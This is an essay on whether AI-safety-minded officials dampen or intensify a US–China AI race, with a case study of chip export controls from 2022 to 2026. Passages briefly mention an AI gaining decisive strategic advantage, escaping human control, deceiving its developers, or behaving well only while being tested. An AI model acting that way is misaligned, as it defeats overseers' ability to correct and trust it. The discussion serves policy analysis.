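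Only appointees and the senior staff around them can do much to shape government-wide rules or talks with Beijing. They have to win over everyone who must sign a document, and Toner thinks skill at this separates people who have an effect in government from those who don't. They also have to defend the administration's line while they serve. In *The Myth of the AI Race*, published in Foreign Affairs, Colin Kahl, the Pentagon's top policy official until 2023, disputed the idea of a race with a finish line only after he had left office, when he was free to disagree but no longer had a say in the policy.

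The machine-learning researcher with an offer from a Pentagon office that plans the military's use of AI would have a role closest to a program manager's. She could probably get requirements for better testing into a few contracts and, with luck, into a directive that lasted for years. She would have little chance to change her superiors' beliefs about China, and almost none to talk to anyone there.

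## How insiders could amplify the race

The machine-learning researcher could also make the race worse, even if she never wrote anything alarming about China. Her colleagues might remember only part of what she told them, or use her reputation to support claims she would not make herself. She might pick up the office's way of talking and, later, its opinions. She might win an argument for "safety" and then find that the office meant something else by the word. None of this requires bad faith on her part, and much of it would be hard to notice from inside the office.

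### Half the message gets through

The usual case for worrying about AGI is that it may be only a few years away, that it would give enormous power to whoever controlled it, and that nobody knows how to ensure that anyone could control it. An official who believes all three claims has good reason to be careful, but an expert who convinces him of only the first two gives him more reason to hurry.

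Of everything safety-minded staff tell their agencies about AI, the warning about control is the easiest to overlook. Defense agencies know from long experience how to respond to news of a powerful weapon that a rival might get first, but they have almost no experience with a weapon that might pursue its own goals.

Something like this may have happened under President Biden. According to Transformer, three ideas became popular in American policy circles after ChatGPT came out in late 2022: "short timelines" (AGI would come soon), "fast takeoffs" (it would come suddenly) and decisive strategic advantage. The last two had been central to *Superintelligence*, the 2014 book by the philosopher Nick Bostrom that did much to start the field of AI safety. Bostrom used them to explain why humanity might get only one chance to build such a system correctly, and he thought the AI itself could gain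 the decisive advantage. Officials in Washington thought of a country gaining it instead. They concluded that the United States had to keep China from reaching AGI first, which left out Bostrom's main worry.

Transformer also reports that Open Philanthropy funded CSET, RAND and the Horizon Fellowship, which placed AI fellows in congressional offices, agencies and think tanks during Biden's term. Open Philanthropy is also Transformer's main funder, so the outlet had little motive to exaggerate the foundation's part in spreading race framing. But Transformer names no official who learned these ideas from a safety-minded colleague, and it quotes no internal document. Race framing plausibly reached the White House through the AI safety community, but nobody has traced each step.

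The best-known evidence of what Biden's officials believed comes from Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025), a column based partly on a phone call from Jake Sullivan three days before he left office. The column reports that every conversation with the officials came back to China. It adds that they had some concerns about ethics, misinformation and lost jobs, but it doesn't mention loss of control. However, the officials are anonymous, and the strongest claim, that nothing else mattered, is the writers' paraphrase.

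Sullivan had taken in more of the warning than that. He told Axios that he was no "AI doomer" but that the government had to be honest about the risks, and he urged Trump to work with Xi Jinping on a global framework for AI. In his own words, he listed the dangers as lethal weapons in many hands, lost jobs and misinformation, while the chance of unleashing something with unforeseen capabilities appears only in the writers' summary of his views. He did mention existential risk in the longer interview that 80,000 Hours republished, so he knew the argument but did not lead with it.

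Officials might have been just as worried about China if nobody had told them about AGI. Transformer dates American fears of losing an AI race to 2017, when China published its plan to lead the world in AI. Mark Esper, then defense secretary, warned about China's ambitions in 2019. In June 2025 another edition of Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025) described one of the few beliefs Trump and Biden shared, which was that either America would lead in AI or communist China would dominate the world. Yet several of Trump's AI advisers did not expect AGI soon. Race framing therefore does not depend on the safety argument, though that argument may have strengthened it under Biden.

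Some safety-minded people have wondered whether they should have kept quiet. In the forum dispute over the commission's AGI proposal, one participant told them they had no right to be surprised after years of telling the world that superintelligence was imminent and immensely powerful. Another asked whether the alternative was to lie, and said that many people in the field had kept such beliefs to themselves, which probably hadn't helped because the power of AI becomes obvious as it arrives. If that is right, silence would only have delayed officials' interest, though a delay of a few years might have been worth having. Insiders who do speak can at least tell a general that a weapon may not obey him before they tell him how powerful it is, which will make the warning harder to forget.

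### Borrowed credibility

An attempt to frame AI as a security threat (a "securitizing move") is more persuasive when the speaker is credible, and a safety-minded insider can lend credibility to claims she did not make. Suppose a Pentagon office reports that China will soon have AI that can plan a war. If the office employs a well-known safety researcher, a skeptical senator may assume that she checked the claim, even if nobody showed it to her.

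Access to secrets can have a similar effect. Axios introduced Sullivan's warning by mentioning his "wide access to the world's secrets", but someone without a clearance who followed the AI companies closely could have given much the same warning.

Officials who want a crash program can also draw credibility from researchers outside government. In May 2023, hundreds of scientists and executives signed a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety that listed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells classify the statement as language that presents a threat to all humanity. It names no enemy, but these officials can quote the scientists on how dangerous AI is and name an enemy themselves.

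A government can also borrow credibility by using its own doubters to calm its critics. *How Could Vietnam Happen?* (Thomson, 1968) describes this practice during the Vietnam War. James Thomson, an East Asia specialist at the State Department and the White House from 1961 to 1966, was trying to explain how able and decent people had produced such a disastrous policy. As opposition to the war grew, he wrote, the administration often assigned its internal doubters to soothe doubters outside. His senior colleague on East Asia spent three-quarters of his working days answering letters from important critics and meeting delegations of Quakers, clergymen, academics and housewives. The internal doubters had orders to keep such people away from the busy officials who made policy, most of whom had no doubts. In 1965 Thomson had to prepare a White House pamphlet called *Why Vietnam*, and he fought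 unsuccessfully to add a question mark to the title.

A safety-minded official could easily end up doing similar work. If AI researchers objected to a military program, her superiors might send her to tell them that people who shared their concerns were involved in it. This would be true, but the researchers might then stop objecting even though she had no power to change the program.

It is hard to tell how much a safety researcher's endorsement strengthens hawkish claims about Chinese AI. One could test this by showing officials the same claim with and without the endorsement, but nobody seems to have done so. The commission's AGI proposal suggests that hawkish claims can succeed without such endorsements, since safety-minded people gave it no visible support. An expert whom hawks respect can also use her credibility to tell them that a threat is exaggerated, as CSET's analysts did. But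 her superiors decide when to cite her, and they have less reason to do so when she disagrees with them.

### The office supplies the vocabulary

New officials learn to write the way their agency writes, and agencies differ a lot, as Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells found in their study of 25 texts from government bodies, technical organizations and experts, and the press. They labeled passages with 30 codes for themes such as "risk" or "adversary", taking the first codes from securitization theory and adding others after an initial reading. For some documents, they also calculated each theme's share of the labels.

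| Share of labels | Biden's 2023 executive order | National Security Commission on AI | Congressional Research Service, 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Militarization | 1.60% | 10.67% | 43.7% |
| Regulation | 20.32% | 3.34% | not given |
| Adversary | not given | 5.5% | 6.21% |

Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells think the differences reflect each body's purpose, but some of them must come from the type of document. An executive order gives agencies instructions, so it contains a lot about rules. The Congressional Research Service gives members of Congress neutral briefings, and its report has by far the highest share for militarization because it is about AI and national security. Few people would conclude from that that its staff were the most hawkish of the three groups of writers.

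It is also unclear which of the commission's reports Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells analyzed. They cite the interim report of November 2019 but counted 696 references to China, which would be about seven per page in a document of roughly 100 pages. That number would fit better with the final report, published in March 2021, which has more than 750 pages. The date matters because they also suggest, tentatively, that threat language was more common under Trump and risk language under Biden. A report from March 2021 would not fit that pattern neatly, although the commission wrote most of it before Biden took office.

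Jason Matheny, who had studied existential risk at Oxford and founded CSET, was a member of the commission when it issued both reports. The commission still used the language of threats. According to Transformer, it warned in 2021 that China's "plans, resources and progress should concern all Americans". But Matheny was one of 15 commissioners, so the text is a poor guide to his own opinions, and it might have been harsher without him. The study has only 25 texts and no comparable commission that lacked such a member, so it can show that certain kinds of language go with certain kinds of institution, but not how an institution affects the people who join it.

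The study's texts from technical organizations, such as the statements Chinese and Western scientists wrote together in Oxford, Beijing and Venice, are mostly about protecting humanity. This contrast with the security bodies' texts would appear if people changed their language when they entered government, but also if the two groups had always thought differently. A better test would compare what individuals wrote before and after they entered government.

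A government body's mandate can shape what is discussed at its hearings. Helen Toner told Wiblin and Harris that Congress had set up the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission to look for the dangers of engagement with China. The hearing where she testified was therefore about what to worry about and what to restrict. She was impressed by how well informed the questions were, but even a witness who gives reassuring answers to such questions helps to produce a report about danger.

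People can also pick up race framing without joining an agency. In August 2023 the Center for AI Safety wrote in its newsletter that the United States and China had been "competing for access to these chips for years". A safety researcher objected that the buyers were mostly companies, and that Google and Microsoft cared far more about each other's supply than about Alibaba's. Another person defended the national framing on the grounds that companies pay taxes and create jobs at home, and that in a conflict a government could deny their technology to its rival. National labels therefore have some basis, but they encourage readers to imagine two governments directing two national programs, which was not how companies were developing AI.

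People sometimes deliberately adopt the language of threat without believing it. Cerny and Truex (2024), in *Under Pressure*, interviewed 55 American foreign policy professionals and found that many phrased recommendations in the prevailing language of threat to make them more persuasive, which the paper calls discourse mirroring. For example, an insider who wanted to test AI models for hidden flaws might write that untested models would give China an advantage. One interviewee called the result "hawkflation", because people come across as more hawkish than they are. The Wire China's *America's foreign policy hands talk tough on China* (2025), which covered the same study, listed unwritten rules for staying credible, such as avoiding the word "cooperation" and, even more so, "engagement".

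An insider might reasonably think this a minor drawback if it gets the models tested. But it mostly harms other people, who read her memo and conclude that one more colleague is a hawk. Cerny and Truex suspect that foreign policy professionals overestimate how much their colleagues favor confrontation. In the anonymous half of their survey, about 78 percent of respondents agreed that the United States should cooperate with China on shared concerns, after an adjustment for the small number of Republicans. An official who proposed talks about AI might have more support among her colleagues than she could tell from what they said.

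### What dissent costs

One participant in the forum dispute had the impression that people working on AI policy in Washington were more hawkish on China than others who feared an AI catastrophe. The participant guessed that most of them had become hawkish after arriving, because it is hard in Washington to say that AI will be immensely powerful but that there is no urgent need to beat China to it, so people come to hold a view that is easier to express. The participant was not sure of this explanation and added that there were also respectable arguments for beating China. Another participant recalled that beating China was the mainstream view among effective altruists before ChatGPT. If that is right, a simpler explanation may be that the people in Washington kept this view while others changed their minds.

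The survey by Cerny and Truex offers some support for the guess that voicing moderate views is risky, though it covered China policy in general, not AI. In 2023 they wrote to 7,841 people at 102 think tanks and similar organizations, and 495 took part. They told half that their answers were anonymous and asked the other half to enter their names, which only the researchers would see. If people were hiding moderate views, the named group should have sounded more hawkish.

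Attaching respondents' names to their answers hardly changed the answers overall. The researchers found a consistent difference only among the 108 people who said that they or their colleagues had felt social pressure over China. These people were more likely to call China an enemy and to want to contain it quickly when their names were attached. The shift was between a quarter and half a point on a five-point scale, which is large for a survey. About a third of the least hawkish quarter of respondents reported pressure, compared with 16 percent of the most hawkish quarter. Of the 75 written descriptions of pressure, 60 were about pressure to be more hawkish.

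The finding about the 108 is exploratory, since Cerny and Truex had not planned to analyze that group separately. They also asked about pressure at the end of the survey, so having to give a name might have affected who reported pressure. The experiment did not support their original prediction that junior people would shift most, although younger people did describe more pressure in the interviews. Only 3 percent of the respondents worked for the government at the time. The results are consistent with a minority adapting and most people saying what they think.

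Selection may matter as much as adaptation. Cerny and Truex noticed that people gravitated toward institutions that already shared their views. *What Do Think Tanks Think?* found that think-tank experts scored almost half a standard deviation higher than professors of international relations on "militant internationalism", a measure of support for using force abroad. A comparison at a single point in time cannot show whether think tanks hire hawks or make their staff more hawkish. The difference may not matter much for the country's policy, but the researcher with the job offer would want to know, since only adaptation could change her views.

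The need for a security clearance also affects who takes these jobs. Toner, who is Australian, expected her months in Beijing to hinder a future clearance more than her nationality would. She also thought it was probably hard to hold and express views that both governments would accept. People who wanted to keep spending time in China would have to censor themselves more, and those who wanted a clearance had reason to stay away from the country. Several Asian American professionals told Cerny and Truex that others treated their knowledge of China as a sign of divided loyalty.

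Thomson described a more brutal version of the same process. In the early 1950s, after the Communists won in China, Senate committees publicly attacked American diplomats who had reported frankly on the losing side's weaknesses. The State Department's Far East bureau lost its best China experts, and the new leaders who reorganized it in the early 1960s made almost no effort to bring them back. Officers in Vietnam remembered what had happened to their colleagues and were less candid about the Viet Cong's strengths. As the war became more important, the remaining specialists also lost influence because overworked senior generalists took over sensitive questions.

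Thomson's best-known idea is the "effectiveness" trap. An official's most important asset is a reputation for being effective, which takes years to build and can be ruined by colleagues whispering that he is losing his effectiveness. So he keeps quiet now to be heard later on something more important. He doesn't resign in protest for the same reason, since he might still prevent a few bad things by staying. Thomson thought the temptation was overwhelming, even for rich and famous officials with nothing left to prove.

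People who did speak up were treated more gently, in a way Thomson called domestication. George Ball, the second-ranking official at the State Department, had serious doubts about the war. His colleagues made him the official devil's advocate and sometimes invited him to present his case. Ball felt he had fought for what was right, his colleagues felt they had listened, and the escalation continued. President Johnson is said to have greeted another doubter, Bill Moyers, as "Mr. Stop-the-Bombing". Thomson admits he enjoyed it when his White House superior called him his "favorite dove".

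A safety-minded insider could fall into the same trap over a single sentence in a draft strategy. Suppose the draft refers to "China's program to build AGI", and she knows of no evidence that one exists. If she objects, she may use up the goodwill she needs next month to get a testing requirement into a contract. Staying silent might even be the right choice that day. But she could make the same argument next month, and may spend years saving up influence that she never uses.

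Thomson was himself one of the silent officials, so he had a personal reason to describe the pressure as irresistible. He also concedes that things might have gone wrong faster if Ball had said nothing. His account shows that dissenters can stay in office for years without changing a policy, but not that their presence made it worse. The president supported the escalation, and Ball probably would not have stopped it by resigning in 1965.

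People may also change their minds because they learn something. Toner told Wiblin and Harris how much it had affected her to see the Chinese government use AI for surveillance in Xinjiang, where it was imprisoning Muslims. In 2018 she had helped write a report on malicious uses of AI that was meant to win agreement everywhere, and a year later she thought such a report would be much harder to write. Someone who became more hawkish for that reason would not be adapting to Washington, though the two kinds of change look alike from outside.

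### When "safety" comes to mean something else

Getting the word "safety" into a military document may achieve less than an insider thinks. In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, Khlaaf and Myers West (2025) argue that AI companies and AI safety organizations have changed the word's meaning, and that this helps armed forces adopt unreliable systems. Both work at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry.

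In engineering, a system is safe if it is sufficiently unlikely to harm people or their surroundings in a particular use, so someone first has to decide how much risk is acceptable. Khlaaf and Myers West trace this approach to Chauncey Starr, an engineer who worked on the Manhattan Project and later on nuclear power. Starr thought experts should measure the risks and society should decide, through its political institutions, which ones to accept. For nuclear power he proposed an upper limit of 100 deaths a year per million people, comparable to the risks of everyday life. Engineers still use such thresholds. One common scale has four levels, ranging from systems that may fail once in every 10 to 100 times they are needed to systems that may fail at most once in 10,000.

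Suppose an army wants a model that picks out enemy vehicles in drone footage. A safety engineer would ask how often it may mistake an ambulance for a tank, and would test it in the dust and bad light where soldiers will use it. An AI safety researcher might instead ask whether the model can help someone make a pathogen, or whether it would deceive its developers. The model could do very well on the researcher's questions and still mark one ambulance in 20 as a target. An official who reads that it has "passed safety testing" may not realize that nobody has tested how often it mistakes ambulances for targets.

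Khlaaf and Myers West think race framing makes the confusion worse. If losing to China is the greatest danger, almost any risk from an unreliable system can seem worth taking. They point to Task Force Lima, a Pentagon group that was supposed to work out how to evaluate generative AI. In their account, it tested for general capabilities instead of applying the military's own safety standards, and its work ended with a new "rapid capabilities" cell for fast experiments. Few details are available about how that cell will test AI systems. They fear that adversaries could exploit flaws in unreliable systems, so that hurrying to beat China would leave American forces weaker.

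They mention in passing that Britain's AI Security Institute has taken a similar approach to testing. The institute's renaming is a better-known example of a change in vocabulary. Britain founded it in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, with catastrophic risk as a central concern, and renamed it in February 2025. The government said the institute would concentrate on dangers such as AI-aided weapons, cyberattacks and crime, and would not work on bias or freedom of speech. People who wanted AI policy to cover discrimination lost more from this than people who feared catastrophe, because the institute kept studying how humans might lose control of AI, and that July it announced a fund of about £15 million for alignment research. A safety-minded official might well have accepted the new name to protect that work from a change in political mood. The new name also made the institute sound more like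 part of the national security system.

Khlaaf and Myers West probably blame AI safety organizations for too much. The Pentagon cut short its testing of the Osprey long before anyone could have borrowed a loose meaning of "safety" from AI researchers, and Paul Scharre, who has warned about this kind of haste, is close to the safety-minded side. Traditional methods also require a defined use and a list of ways a system can fail, so they do not easily cover a general-purpose model that people use for thousands of tasks, or one that behaves well only while it is being tested. An army would need both traditional and AI safety testing. A good insider could insist on both, but she would have to specify the tests, because asking for "safety" would not guarantee either kind.

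The word "safety" also causes trouble between governments. *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities* (Guo and Zhang, 2026) compares official texts on AI from the European Union, the United States and China, and argues that the three use the same terms for different things. European officials treat AI as a product to certify, American officials as a system to optimize, and Chinese officials as part of the country's social and technical infrastructure. If the paper is right, American and Chinese negotiators could sign a statement about "AI safety" with different ideas of what they had promised.

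### The trouble with talking about security at all

A critic of race framing can reinforce it too. Jef Huysmans, a scholar of security, described this problem in work on migration to Europe in the 1990s and early 2000s. A researcher who shows that officials exaggerate the danger from migrants has to write about migrants and danger together, and readers may get more used to thinking of migration as a security question. Huysmans called this a normative dilemma, because scholars who think that language helps create security problems can't treat their own writing as harmless.

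CSET's 2019 estimate of Chinese spending on AI research, for example, was evidence against an exaggerated fear. But it answered the hawks' question of which government spent more, and so helped make that the natural question to ask. If the next estimate showed China ahead, people reassured by the first would have reason for alarm.

The dilemma is a weak argument for saying nothing. If the people who doubt a threat stay silent, officials will hear only from those who believe in it. Huysmans also did not measure how strong the effect is, and correcting a wildly exaggerated number surely calms people more than mentioning China alarms them. A cautious insider could still sometimes ask what would make both countries safer instead of which one is winning.

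Whether to present a problem as a security threat may depend on the problem. In a 2006 article, *Should HIV/AIDS Be Securitized?*, the political scientist Stefan Elbe weighed the costs and benefits of doing so for HIV/AIDS. The UN Security Council had debated the epidemic as a threat to peace in January 2000, the first time it had treated a health problem that way. Elbe argued that the security framing led governments that had ignored the disease to pay attention to it and fund a response. He thought security arguments might also help poor countries override drug patents, because trade rules contain an exception for national security.

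He also saw harms. Security language could shift the response from health ministries and patients' groups to armies and intelligence agencies, which might disregard the rights of people with the virus. Governments might treat soldiers and officials first because the state depended on them. And after years of work against stigma, others might again see people with HIV as a danger. Elbe thought people who used security language should know these risks and keep presenting AIDS as a problem of health and development as well, but he did not conclude that everyone should avoid it.

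Safety-minded insiders could follow the same advice, and the gains and harms would be similar. Security language might bring money for testing AI models, but it might also get the results classified and cast suspicion on Chinese-born researchers. An important difference from AIDS is that a rival government, unlike a virus, may change its behavior when another government declares it a threat to national security.

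## Chip export controls as a test case

On October 7, 2022, the Biden administration all but stopped sales to China of the most advanced AI chips and much of the equipment for making them. Safety-minded insiders probably helped make this policy, and Beijing has had more than four years to respond to it. Some people who fear an AI catastrophe like the controls because they hold China back without requiring the United States to go faster, while others think the controls gave China a reason to race.

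### What the controls restrict

Developers train large AI models on thousands of specialized chips. Nvidia, an American company, designs most of them, and TSMC, a Taiwanese company, manufactures them. *Securing the AGI Laurel*, a paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, puts the number used to train GPT-4 at about 25,000 and cites forecasts that a single leading model could need millions by 2030. A country that can't buy these chips has to make them, and the machines for making them come mainly from the United States, Japan and the Netherlands.

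The October 2022 rule closed off both routes. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) requires exporters to get a license to send China chips above a certain performance, computers that contain them, or specified chipmaking machines. The bureau, part of the Commerce Department, reviews most applications with a "presumption of denial", meaning it usually refuses them. It reviews applications to supply American or allied companies' factories in China case by case. The rule also covers many foreign goods that depend on American technology, so a Taiwanese factory that uses American tools can't fill the Chinese orders either. The rule did not cover AI models themselves.

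The bureau said it imposed the controls because China was using advanced computing to speed up military decisions, design nuclear weapons and missiles, and monitor its citizens. It did not list the danger of AI escaping human control. This reasoning follows threat logic because it names an adversary and justifies a measure outside normal practice. The bureau also issued the controls on machinery without first taking public comment, citing an "urgent need" to counter China.

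### From the think tank to the White House

The first Trump administration had tried out the legal tools on Huawei, the Chinese telecommunications company. In 2019 it barred sales of American technology to Huawei without a license, which did little because companies could supply the same goods from abroad. In 2020 it extended the restriction to foreign products that relied on American tools or know-how, and TSMC had to stop selling to Huawei.

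The Wire China's *Walling Off China* (2025), based on interviews with more than two dozen current and former officials, reports that analysts outside the government saw a wider use for these tools. Chris McGuire, who led research at the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI), recalled realizing that the chip supply chain had a chokepoint and that Trump's officials had shown how to exploit it. The commission recommended export controls on China in its 2021 report.

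CSET was working on the same idea. In *Maintaining China's Dependence on Democracies for Advanced Computer Chips*, Khan and Flynn (2020) pointed out that China was spending tens of billions of dollars on chip factories that would need foreign machines. They argued that if the United States, Japan and the Netherlands refused to sell those machines, China would find it nearly impossible to run advanced factories for the foreseeable future. They wanted China to keep relying on democracies for the best chips, so that democracies could refuse particular buyers and uses, such as weapons and surveillance, without ending all chip sales.

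Another brief, CSET's *Securing Semiconductor Supply Chains*, argued that control over chip production would let democracies ensure that AI and other technologies were "developed and deployed safely and ethically". This is loosely a safety argument, but the phrase could refer to anything from police cameras to runaway AI.

Saif Khan and three of his CSET colleagues then went to work for Biden. Jason Matheny, CSET's founder and a member of the NSCAI, took a senior White House post on technology and national security. Tarun Chhabra ran the technology directorate of the National Security Council (NSC), where Khan also worked. Ben Buchanan was a director for technology and national security before becoming the White House special adviser on AI, according to CSIS's *International AI Policy* (2024). Chhabra and Buchanan had also co-written CSET reports that called for tighter controls on chips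 and chipmaking equipment.

The evidence of what each man did in office is strongest for Chhabra. Several former officials told The Wire China that he was a key architect of the policy and got the Commerce, Defense, Energy and State departments to cooperate. The same article says that Khan helped design the controls. The evidence for Matheny and Buchanan depends more on where they worked. A WIRED report, as summarized by Transformer, traced the key work to people who had overlapped at CSET and the White House science office, and named Matheny, Chhabra and Buchanan. But overlapping careers show only that they had the opportunity to shape the policy together, and Matheny had left to run RAND by the time the rule came out. ChinaTalk's interview *Ben Buchanan on AI and Cyber* credits a small White House team with moving on the controls before most people grasped what was coming in AI, but Buchanan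 was on that team, so the interview is not independent evidence.

Some controls would probably have come without any safety-minded staff. Biden's incoming staff had instructions to work on chipmaking equipment before he took office, and Jake Sullivan backed the plan. Both parties in Congress welcomed the controls, and Republicans asked for more. Biden approved the plan by early 2022. Officials were still negotiating with Japan and the Netherlands that August, when Nancy Pelosi visited Taiwan and China fired missiles into the surrounding waters. A former official said that China's reaction made it easier to act but was not the reason for the controls.

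The ban on AI chips themselves is more likely to have depended on the CSET group. The ban surprised the industry, and one consultant called it "a strangling". It came weeks before ChatGPT, when few other officials were thinking about how much computing power AI would need. But the group may not all have been safety-minded. Of the four, only Matheny has a well-known record of working on catastrophic risk, and the others may simply have wanted the United States to stay ahead.

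### Why both sides claim the policy

If chip export controls temper the race, they do so by lengthening the American lead without hurrying anyone. One would then expect Chinese models to fall further behind, or at least stop catching up. One would also expect the controls not to speed up American companies, and someone in the United States to use the extra time for caution.

Export controls may have amplified the race because of how they looked from Beijing. Three weeks before the rule, Sullivan said that staying a couple of generations ahead in chips was no longer enough and that the United States must keep "as large of a lead as possible". A Chinese official could reasonably conclude that no concession would satisfy Washington. If Chinese officials did conclude that, China would be likely to retaliate, spend more on its own chips, buy fewer American ones, become less willing to talk about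 AI, and treat AI as a contest it must not lose.

Both readings could be correct. The controls might slow Chinese companies for five years and also harden Chinese leaders for much longer.

However, the claim that chip controls leave the American pace unchanged is doubtful. CSIS describes them as half of a strategy whose other half is expanding American computing power. Chips that China can't use may also end up with American developers. In a link to another of its reports, The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) noted that data centers in Asia began sounding out American clients to replace Chinese ones after the United States tightened the rules again in November 2026. The hourly price of using an Nvidia B300 chip had fallen by 7 percent since the end of October. The controls may not have caused that drop, but cheaper computing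 would help American companies go faster.

### China's drive for its own chips

China retaliated against the controls. After another round in December 2024, it banned exports of minerals used in chipmaking to the United States, and a week later it opened an antitrust investigation into Nvidia, according to Axios' *Biden ratchets up AI chip war with China* (2024). In 2025 it restricted exports of rare earths.

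China also worked harder to make its own chips. In August 2023, Huawei released a phone with an advanced processor made by a Chinese company. Many people in Washington had thought China could not yet make such a chip. The Cipher Brief's *Export Controls Backfire* argues that the controls gained time but also pushed Chinese companies to build a separate system of chips and software, free of Western influence.

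But Beijing wanted chip independence long before 2022. CSIS's *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls* cites a Chinese plan from September 2015 to replace most imports in key industries, including semiconductors, within ten years. The United States did not restrict sales to ZTE, another Chinese telecommunications company, until April 2018. Matthew Pottinger, deputy national security adviser in Trump's first term, quotes a 2020 speech in which Xi Jinping said China should make other countries more dependent on its production to deter them from cutting off supplies. By then the United States had cut off ZTE for a time and restricted Huawei, so the speech may have been a response to American controls.

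The 2022 rule may have changed the behavior of Chinese companies more than the aims of the Chinese state. In 2023 Helen Toner and her co-authors found far more Chinese models trained on Nvidia chips than on Chinese ones. As long as companies could buy better American chips, they had little reason to help Huawei improve its own. Once they could no longer count on Nvidia, their interests moved closer to the government's.

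American officials have disagreed about how many advanced chips China can make. In June 2025 Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, told lawmakers that China would make only about 200,000 that year, far fewer than it needed. Two months later David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, criticized Biden's officials for assuming that China could not make enough to export, The Wire China reported.

History suggests that any time the controls gain will run out. *Hard Then, Harder Now* (2025) studies CoCom, the committee through which Western countries restricted technology sales to the Soviet bloc during the Cold War, and concludes that such controls tend to weaken with age. Huawei, which the first Trump administration expected to cripple, adapted and came back arguably stronger. Anyone who supports the controls to gain time for safety research therefore has to use that time soon.

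The 2022 rule's wide reach also weakened Khan and Flynn's original argument. If China depends on foreign chips, the seller can supply a hospital but refuse an army laboratory, or perhaps require safety tests as a condition of sale. That leverage disappears if nobody in China can buy the best chips. CNAS (2023) called the controls too blunt because they applied even to harmless commercial buyers, and warned that they could erode "a key lever for AI governance". Khan seems to have moved toward denying China chips more broadly. In 2025, when Trump considered allowing sales of a weakened version of Nvidia's next chip, Khan said that unlimited sales would be "tantamount to canceling the chip control policy".

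A drive to make chips is also different from a race to AGI. Transformer found no concerted Chinese government effort to concentrate computing power, which a serious state AGI program would need. China's five-year plan of March 2026 refers only to exploring ways to develop general AI. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, told Transformer that with fewer advanced chips and less money, Chinese companies would be unwise to bet everything on scaling up to AGI. These shortages may have steered them toward cheaper models and practical uses. If so, the controls intensified the contest over chips but made a Chinese race to AGI less likely, at least for a few years.

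### DeepSeek and the size of the gap

The DeepSeek model that startled investors in January 2025 showed what a very good team could do with chips it bought through a gap in the 2022 rule. It revealed little about how the team would have managed without those chips, although many people took it as proof that the controls had failed. DeepSeek reported that it had trained the underlying model on 2,048 of Nvidia's H800 chips, which Nvidia had designed for China to comply with the rule and sold there legally until the Commerce Department banned them in 2023. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told a Chinese interviewer in 2024 that the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money.

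The early controls still allowed a lot of trade. Nvidia's revenue from China almost tripled between 2022 and 2024, according to The Wire China, although China's share of the company's sales fell from 21 to 13 percent because sales elsewhere grew faster. This fits neither reading well, because the two economies were not separating quickly and China could still buy some kinds of useful chips.

The gap between the two countries' models has not widened either. Estimates of it shrank from two or three years in 2023 to about eight months in 2026. These estimates come from different people using different methods, but they don't support the prediction that China would fall further behind.

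Supporters of the controls can answer that China might have caught up completely without them, which is possible but can't be tested. Chinese companies have also used distillation, in which developers train a model on the answers of a more capable one. This helps a company with few chips stay close behind the leader, but it is much less useful for overtaking, because it requires a better model to learn from. The gap in the ability to build something new may therefore be larger than the gap in test scores.

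DeepSeek's success also weakened the argument that export controls tempered the race. Scarce chips gave the company a reason to find more efficient ways to train models, and it published many of them. American companies could apply the same methods to far more chips, so controls meant to slow China may have helped developers in both countries.

### How Trump loosened the controls and then tightened them

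The controls have changed often enough to allow a rough test of how China responds.

| Date | Change | Effect on China's access |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Licenses for top AI chips and chipmaking machines, usually refused | Tighter |
| October 2023 | Ban extended to the A800 and H800, which Nvidia had designed for China | Tighter |
| December 2024 | New limits on advanced memory chips and more chipmaking machines | Tighter |
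| April 2025 | Ban on the H20, another Nvidia chip for China | Tighter |
| July–August 2025 | Ban on the H20 reversed | Looser |
| January 2026 | Case-by-case review for chips such as the H200 | Looser |
| November 2026 | Licenses for chips in foreign data centers that serve Chinese companies | Tighter |

The government began licensing H20 sales in August 2025, after Nvidia agreed to give it 15 percent of the revenue, according to ITIF's *Export Controls Should Advance US Semiconductor Leadership* (2025). According to Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*, the January 2026 change required exporters to certify that American buyers had enough supply, have the chips tested by an outside party in the United States, and guard against misuse by remote users. Even so, the H200 is better than the H100, which Biden's officials had hurried to keep from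 China in 2022.

After Washington eased its controls, China halted or discouraged purchases of certain American chips, according to *US Chips and China*, from the Center for European Policy Analysis. This is surprising if the controls were the main reason for China's chip drive. One explanation is that China always wanted independence, in which case the controls are almost irrelevant to its separation from American suppliers. Another is that after 2022 no Chinese planner would rely on a supplier who might cut him off again, which would make the controls a lasting cause of the separation. Both explanations predict the refusal to buy.

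The Trump administration loosened the controls after losing expertise. In 2025 Trump fired the head of the NSC's technology directorate and then closed the directorate. A former official compared the result to trying to "build a nonproliferation regime with no physicists". That May the administration restricted chip design software in retaliation for China's limits on rare earths, then lifted the restriction in July after Beijing agreed to resume some sales. Dean Ball, who had helped write Trump's AI plan, told The Wire China that the military case for the controls was "a nice lie" and that they were really about economic competition. China had said something similar for years, and Biden's officials had always denied it.

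In November 2026 the same administration tightened the controls. Chinese companies had been getting around the ban by renting Nvidia chips in other countries and using them over the internet. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that suppliers now need a license if they know the chips will go to a data center that provides more than a certain amount of computing to companies with headquarters in China. The limit is 12 million units on the government's scale, or about 760 H100s. If the 25,000 chips that CSIS gives for GPT-4 were A100s, an older Nvidia chip, they would come to roughly ten times the limit. The rule also requires licenses for shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exemption for American companies.

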